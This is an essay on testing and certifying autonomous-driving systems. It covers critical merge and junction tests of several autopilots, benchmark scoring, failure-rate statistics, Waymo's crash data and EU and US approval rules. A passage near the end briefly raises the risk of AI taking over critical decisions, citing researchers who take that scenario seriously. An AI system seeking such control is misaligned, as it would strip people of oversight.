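Apollo, an open-source autopilot from the Chinese company Baidu, needs 17.3 m to stop from 10 m/s. From that distance it takes about 1.6 seconds to reach the merge. A car arriving at the speed limit of 80 km/h covers 35.6 m in that time and needs another 59.5 m to brake, so $x_a$ is 95.1 m. Apollo would then be moving at nearly 12 m/s, which makes $x_f$ 21.8 m. The generator places the other vehicles at and around these distances, with smaller steps wherever the verdict changes. Apollo did well in this example, as it waited when the arriving car was 100 m away or closer and merged safely from 105 m.

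Test results at one speed do not establish how an autopilot will behave at another. Apollo's braking builds up gradually, so it needs 31.7 m to stop if it starts braking at 15 m/s, but only 20.4 m more if it has already braked from 20 m/s to 15 m/s.

The researchers ran 14,506 tests and found defects in 3,962 of them, or 27%. The autopilots tested included open-source ones, such as Autoware, and those built into the Carla and LGSVL driving simulators.

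| Share of tests with a defect | Apollo | Autoware | Carla | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 1% | 18% | 9% | 32% |
| Changing lanes | 33% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 55% | 39% | 47% | 58% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 28% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| All tests | 30% | 23% | 23% | 30% |
| Number of collisions | 23 | 184 | 395 | 803 |

Apollo and LGSVL have nearly the same overall rate for different reasons. Most of Apollo's defects were software failures during lane changes (667) and broken rules at yield signs (500), such as entering the junction while another car was in it. LGSVL's autopilot hit things or was hit. It also failed every traffic-light test, usually because it set off on green, braked when the light turned yellow a moment later and stopped inside the junction. Autoware had no lane-change defects because it never changed lanes.

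The researchers deliberately picked cases near the point where failures cluster, so these percentages are not accident rates. The tests do show how narrow the conditions for a failure can be. At a yield sign, LGSVL's autopilot approached at 10 m/s and collided with a car that started 42.5 m from the junction. When the car started at 41.9 m or 43.1 m, the autopilot broke a rule but did not collide. Random simulation could easily miss a collision that occurs only within a range of about a metre.

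The tests also left out perception. The simulator gave each autopilot the positions and speeds of the other vehicles directly, so none of the 3,962 defects came from perception errors.

### Four end-to-end autopilots

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, applied the same method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. This time the simulator, Carla, supplied artificial sensor data, so perception was part of the test. Because Carla could produce different sensor data for the same configuration, the researchers ran each case five times. The four autopilots have top speeds between 14 and 23 km/h, so the tests may have missed faults that appear only at higher speeds.

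| | Merging | Changing lanes | Yield sign | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | some collisions | some collisions | never waited safely | passed nearly every case |
| MILE | collisions at a few distances | never changed lanes | never waited safely | passed most cases |
| Transfuser | sometimes left the road | never changed lanes | never waited safely | always waited |
| LMDrive | collisions, often left the road | never changed lanes | often turned right instead of going straight | failed every case |

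InterFuser's behaviour could vary widely. In one merging case, five runs gave four different verdicts, from a safe wait to a collision. MILE was consistent when merging. From a standstill, it waited for a car 7.5 m away, hit one that started at 10 m in all five runs, and merged safely at 12.5 m, except where a vehicle blocked the road just beyond the merge. LMDrive, which uses a large language model, sometimes drove onto the pavement after its wrong turn. Transfuser's waiting at the lights was understandable. At its top speed of 4 m/s, it needs five seconds to cross the 20 m junction, and the cross street gets a green light five seconds after yellow begins. This leaves no time for the approach.

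The good results at traffic lights were misleading. Each critical case began just as the light changed from green to yellow, when going ahead is often correct. When the researchers tested a light that was already red, InterFuser and MILE drove straight through it. The earlier tests had missed this basic fault because they included only critical cases.

Li and colleagues conclude that both kinds of autopilot fail critical tests, and that the end-to-end ones have extra problems. Three of the four modular autopilots could wait safely at a yield sign, but none of the four end-to-end ones could. No modular autopilot changed its route or left the road. These results support modular design less than they appear to, because the modular autopilots received the true state of the traffic, while the end-to-end ones had to infer it from images and other sensor data. A fair test would give Apollo and Autoware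 the same sensor data. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from end-to-end learning and how much from having to infer the state of the traffic.

InterFuser also complicates the case for hybrids, because it shows that adding a model-based layer is not enough by itself. It has a model-based safety module that adjusts the speed along the network's planned path to allow for nearby vehicles and their likely movements, but it still ran red lights and drove into junctions in front of other cars. This does not refute Sifakis and Harel, because the module does much less than the explicit decision-making they propose.

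### The Carla Leaderboard

Developers of research autopilots often compare them on the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark of long simulated drives. Its score is

$$S = R \prod_i p_i^{\,n_i},$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_i$ counts incidents of type $i$ and $p_i$ is the penalty for that type: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs two red lights gets $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.7^2 \approx 29$. So does a car that drives perfectly and stalls 29% of the way along.

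The Leaderboard mixes ordinary traffic with ten types of difficult situation. In five of them, somebody breaks the rules or conditions are abnormal. In one, a cyclist crosses the road at 36 km/h when the car is already close. A crash lowers the score whether or not the car could have avoided it. The benchmark also places background traffic at random and starts it from a standstill, so it seldom produces the precise distances that expose faults. Li and colleagues found large discrepancies between the Leaderboard's evaluations and their own. They also found hazards in critical configurations that the Leaderboard missed.

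Critical tests cannot measure how often an autopilot gets into trouble on an ordinary drive. The Leaderboard addresses this question, but its single score is a poor measure because it combines crashes with unfinished routes.

### What this says about commercial cars

Li and colleagues expect the objection that companies build their autopilots much more carefully, and reply that their own results match what people have observed on real roads. This reply is weak because Carla's autopilot normally drives background traffic in a simulator, and a car that cannot exceed 23 km/h is a research prototype. The failure rates therefore provide almost no evidence about Waymo or Tesla.

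The method applies to other cars better than the numerical results do, because any developer can measure how its car brakes and accelerates, calculate the critical distances and run the tests. Rare combinations of conditions matter more for a large fleet, which will eventually encounter some that a single car might never meet.

### Passing the hard case and failing the easy one

Critical testing relies on an assumption that the researchers call rationality. If a car can merge safely with 95 m to the arriving vehicle and 22 m of free road beyond the merge, it should also merge safely when both distances are longer, so one hard test can replace many easier ones. In September 2026 Sifakis wrote that experiments had shown AI driving agents not to be rational in this sense, which "directly raises the question" of what worst-case tests are worth.

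An autopilot that behaves inconsistently needs far more testing. If faults can be a metre wide anywhere in a range of 320 m by 320 m, testing every metre in both dimensions takes 102,400 runs for each speed and type of situation. Grouping equivalent scenarios also becomes less reliable, because it assumes the autopilot behaves consistently.

All four end-to-end autopilots failed some case after passing a harder one, but so did Apollo, which is modular and had perfect information about the traffic. In one set of tests, Apollo waited at a merge with the arriving car 90 m away. It merged safely when the vehicle beyond the merge was 5 to 30 m away, but when that vehicle was 90 m away or more, which should have been easier, Apollo drove into the side of the arriving car.

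Some of this inconsistency may come from the other cars rather than from odd decisions by the tested car. An autopilot also drives the arriving vehicle, which can go faster when it has more free road, so the "easier" case is not easier in every respect. In another set of merging tests, Apollo went first when the arriving car started 65 to 80 m away but mostly waited at 90 to 150 m. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arriving car, which stopped and let Apollo in when it was closer, but shifted sideways in its lane and drove past when it had enough time. The assumption still fails, because drivers on real roads also react to each other.

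Sifakis blames a lack of understanding and common sense in current AI. The 2024 experiment suggested a more ordinary possibility, "sloppy design", which fits Apollo better. Rationality in this narrow sense does not require understanding. For example, a program that goes whenever $x_a$ is at least 95.1 m and $x_f$ is at least 21.8 m makes consistent decisions, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code.

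That is an advantage of explicit decision-making, and Li and colleagues conclude in 2024 that AI should be limited to perception. Their results support a weaker conclusion. The modular autopilots failed more than a quarter of the tests even with perception taken care of, so explicit design makes consistency easier to check but does not guarantee it. Testers can still look for inconsistency directly in a learned autopilot by running each hard case alongside several easier ones and flagging every pair in which only the easier one fails. This finds faults, but it does not reduce the number of tests, because the easier cases must be tested too.

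## The distance from certification

Sifakis and Harel note that independent agencies have mostly decided whether critical systems such as aircraft are safe enough to use, based on established standards and conclusive model-based evidence. They put the resulting level of confidence for aeroplanes at about $10^{-9}$ failures per hour of flight. They think autonomous systems will probably not reach this level, so engineers should limit their ambitions for total autonomy and divide the work between people and machines. However, they allow that new ways of building systems, such as correct-by-construction techniques, might provide guarantees without an explicit model of the whole system.

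In September 2026 Sifakis gave a figure ten times less strict for safety-critical tasks, about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour. He considers even this rate "currently impossible to achieve with AI components".

### What a billion hours would take

Suppose a system fails at random with an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, a fleet has to run without failure until that chance drops to 5%:

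$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

For $10^{-9}$ this comes to 3 billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night covers about 88 million hours a year, so it would need 34 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours, or 54 years. For Sifakis's figure of $10^{-8}$, the same fleet would need 3.4 years.

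The software would also have to stay the same throughout, because a new version may fail in new ways. Sifakis and Harel complain that carmakers change critical software through over-the-air updates, contrary to standard engineering practice.

Aircraft makers rely on models of how parts fail, so they can certify a plane without flying it for billions of hours. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can check the first number by testing and calculate the second. This calculation doesn't apply to two perception networks trained on similar images, because they may both miss the same motorcycle. Without a model of how the networks fail, engineers can only count failures, which takes decades when failures must be this rare.

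### How the target compares with human driving

People don't drive nearly this well. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, or about 550 per billion hours at an assumed average speed of 25 mph. The national rate, which includes freeways, has been a little over one death per 100 million miles in recent years, or roughly 400 per billion hours at 35 mph.

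The aviation target is therefore about 400 to 550 times stricter than human driving, and Sifakis's target is 40 to 55 times stricter. The comparison is rough because the aviation figure covers only failures of the aircraft, while the road figures include cars hit by other drivers, so even a perfect autopilot would be in some fatal crashes. Still, a robot driver ten times safer than people would miss the aviation target by a wide margin, but it would prevent most road deaths if it replaced human drivers.

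### The robotaxi record

The main objection to Sifakis and Harel's standard is that regulators should ask whether machines crash less than people. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles, not by one viral video. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) reports that the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin reached a similar view from Waymo's data.

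The best independent evidence comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. From 2021 to 2024, operators of driverless cars had to report even trivial contact, whereas people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. To make the records comparable, the researchers read the accounts of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with no driver and were involved in 64 of these incidents.

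| | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11–32%) |
| Hitting the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2–37%) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35–103%) |
| Crashes with a pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.08 | 24% (3–169%) |
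| Crashes with a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38–369%) |

The overall advantage is clear, but the study had too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to show a difference for those groups. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where the study counted only two Waymo crashes. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury, which makes the injury figure somewhat too favorable.

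The study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but 50 million miles is too few to show much about the fatal crash rate. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a driver no better than average would have a one in three chance of having none. By the formula above, the result is compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times the human rate.

Waymo's own comparison is newer and larger, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The crash counts below follow from its published rates and differences. The intervals include chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate.

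| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The last row depends on the assumption that people leave 32% of injury crashes unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at junctions, where it had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. It does less well in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169, probably because an autopilot can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

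A company's comparison of its own product deserves some suspicion, but Waymo publishes the underlying data. The insurers' researchers used a different method and found a similar reduction in injury crashes (81%), though they had to use Waymo's mileage figures.

Waymo's safety record is very good by human standards but far worse than aviation's. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about 280 per billion hours, at an average of 25 mph. Other drivers may have been at fault in some of the three crashes.

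### Real miles and simulated miles

Sifakis and Harel direct their objection to mileage arguments at simulation. They object to treating a low risk per simulated mile as a near guarantee of safety, because nobody has shown how simulated miles relate to real ones or how many of the relevant situations they cover.

The first part of this reply does not apply to robotaxis on public roads, because their miles are real and don't have to be converted from simulated ones. Coverage also matters less as long as the cars keep driving in the same areas. Ordinary driving samples situations about as often as they occur, which is what you need to estimate an average crash rate. Waymo's cars have driven 92 million miles in Phoenix, and passengers there next month will mostly encounter the same conditions.

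The objection is stronger when driving conditions change. Waymo's figures include almost no snow, because little falls in the cities it serves, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. In the insurers' study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The 82% reduction might not carry over to a freeway in a Minnesota winter.

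An average is also of little use for predicting failures that affect many cars at once. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but a fleet shares its software, so one bad update could affect thousands of cars on the same day. Nobody could foresee this from a good record before the update. The blocked intersection in San Francisco was a mild case of many cars failing at once.

Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before each release, using its own safety framework and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable. It does not use the crash comparison for this decision, and could hardly do so, because a new release has no crash record yet. It uses the crash record afterward to check the process.

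Teoh and colleagues add that beating the human average does not make a car "safe", since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. An alert, sober driver would be a harder benchmark. Waymo uses that benchmark in its tests of collision avoidance, but such drivers' crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Sifakis calls the argument that AI is "good enough" a "dangerous lure", and opposes using systems where trust is essential unless someone can verify that they are trustworthy. He does not weigh this against the harm of waiting. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance. A regulator who demanded aviation-grade evidence before allowing the cars on the road would have to accept those crashes or explain why the comparison is wrong.

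### Who approves an automated car

The United States relies on self-certification for all cars. A manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the road safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate and order recalls afterwards. The standards traditionally cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so meeting them shows little about how well the software drives. Some states, including California, also require permits.

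Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 possibly reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, but could not calculate a crash rate because they lacked the mileage.

In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires the authority to audit the manufacturer's safety management, assess its safety analysis and test the vehicle. The regulation gives an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, which is 100 times looser than the aviation figure and four or five times stricter than the death rate for human driving in the United States. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running nonstop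 could demonstrate that it meets the target by going about four months without a death, but this evidence would come only after large-scale deployment.

United Nations vehicle regulations are also based on approval before sale, and countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that take over driving within a motorway lane, and since 2023 it has covered speeds of up to 130 km/h. Work on general UN rules for automated driving has focused on audits, a safety case, physical tests and monitoring in service.

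Several technical standards set out what a developer's evidence should contain:

- **UL 4600** requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists the topics that the case must address, but sets no maximum failure rate.
- **ISO 21448** deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because perception is too weak or the specification has a gap. Developers must define the conditions in which the system may operate, detect when it leaves them, and provide a safe fallback, as Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, explain.
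- **ISO/PAS 8800** covers AI components in road vehicles. It asks for safety requirements for the component, control over the training and test data, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

These standards give assessors much more to examine than a mileage figure, but they do not require the conclusive, model-based evidence that Sifakis and Harel associate with certification. A developer can satisfy them with a well-organised argument that rests largely on tests. Al-Refai and colleagues still see a need for a shared assurance framework for AI agents, modelled on aviation's graded certification.

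In 2023 Sifakis and Harel wrote that self-regulation and self-certification should be "a temporary stopgap measure". European rules are partly consistent with this view, because an outside authority makes the decision, though it works mainly from the manufacturer's own argument. The US, by contrast, has let carmakers certify their own vehicles since the 1960s, well before anyone sold an autopilot, so the practice looks fairly permanent.

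### Level 3 and the division of work

If full autonomy is out of reach, people have to do part of the job. One option is for the machine to drive while a person stands ready, as at level 3 of the SAE scale, but Sifakis and Harel consider this "a very risky idea". They describe level 3 as driving under human supervision, which is slightly inaccurate, because SAE's definition allows the person to stop watching the road but requires them to take over when the system signals.

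Sifakis and Harel's worry applies whether the autopilot or the driver initiates the handover. A driver who is asked to take over needs enough information and time to understand the situation. If the driver overrides the autopilot unprompted, the car must be in a state that they can control immediately.

Under Regulation 157, a system that asks the driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car by itself. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. Ten seconds may be plenty for the driver to take over before an expected motorway exit, but at that speed the car would reach an obstacle 100 metres ahead in under three seconds, so the autopilot has to handle emergencies alone.

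At level 4, the machine does all the driving within set limits of place and conditions, and people drive everywhere else. Sifakis and Harel prefer this because a restricted area has fewer kinds of interaction and engineers can install extra equipment there to help perception. They see another large gap between level 4 and level 5, where the car can drive anywhere. Waymo's service is at level 4, and its cars can get advice from remote staff. Its record supports Sifakis and Harel's advice to limit autonomy, although Waymo limited where the cars drive and took the person out of the driving seat.

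### Who answers for the machine

Sifakis and Harel expected the public to forgive machines less readily than people, and two crashes support this. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. According to Teoh and colleagues, these crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

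Sifakis and Harel consider responsibility the larger issue. They see the real danger as software replacing "responsible and accountable human operators" in critical decisions on a massive scale. They do not believe that computers will overtake human intelligence and plot to take over society, but they offer no argument against this scenario. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, both consider a takeover a serious risk. The two dangers are also compatible, since handing critical decisions to software makes it easier for software to gain control.

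Sifakis has since explained why he thinks accountability cannot simply pass to the machine. People trust a new driver after a short test because they assume that the driver understands the world, knows the rules and has something to lose. An autopilot that passes the same test has shown only that it behaved well in the test. A court can fine or imprison a driver, but a penalty for a machine is just a negative score. This is a good argument against giving autopilots an ordinary driving test. It is a weaker argument against relying on a record of 271 million miles, because no new driver can offer that kind of evidence.

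In an interview on 21 October 2026, at the launch of a robotaxi research project in China, Sifakis called it unacceptable for the people who develop a system to judge whether it is safe (吴, 2026, *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*). He wants independent regulators and opposes evaluation bodies set up by AI companies. He also said that nobody should use an unsafe system, and that developers and manufacturers must answer for any harm their systems cause, without the excuse that a system was too clever or unpredictable.

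Sifakis also rejected calls to slow AI down for safety. He accepts that groups of AI agents pose a real threat to cybersecurity, but suspects that companies advertise their agents' hacking abilities partly to pressure governments and the public. He thinks the problem to solve is who bears responsibility. Assigning responsibility works tolerably well for cars, where a crash has identifiable victims and a company that can pay them. It would do little about the scenario that worries Hinton and Christiano, because liability applies after the harm and needs courts that can still enforce it.

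Independent evaluators would remove the conflict of interest, but they would face the same technical problem as the companies. Sifakis said in the interview that the industry still lacks adequate methods for judging scientifically whether a self-driving system is safe. Until someone develops them, an independent agency would have to rely on much the same tests, safety cases and crash records as the companies use now.
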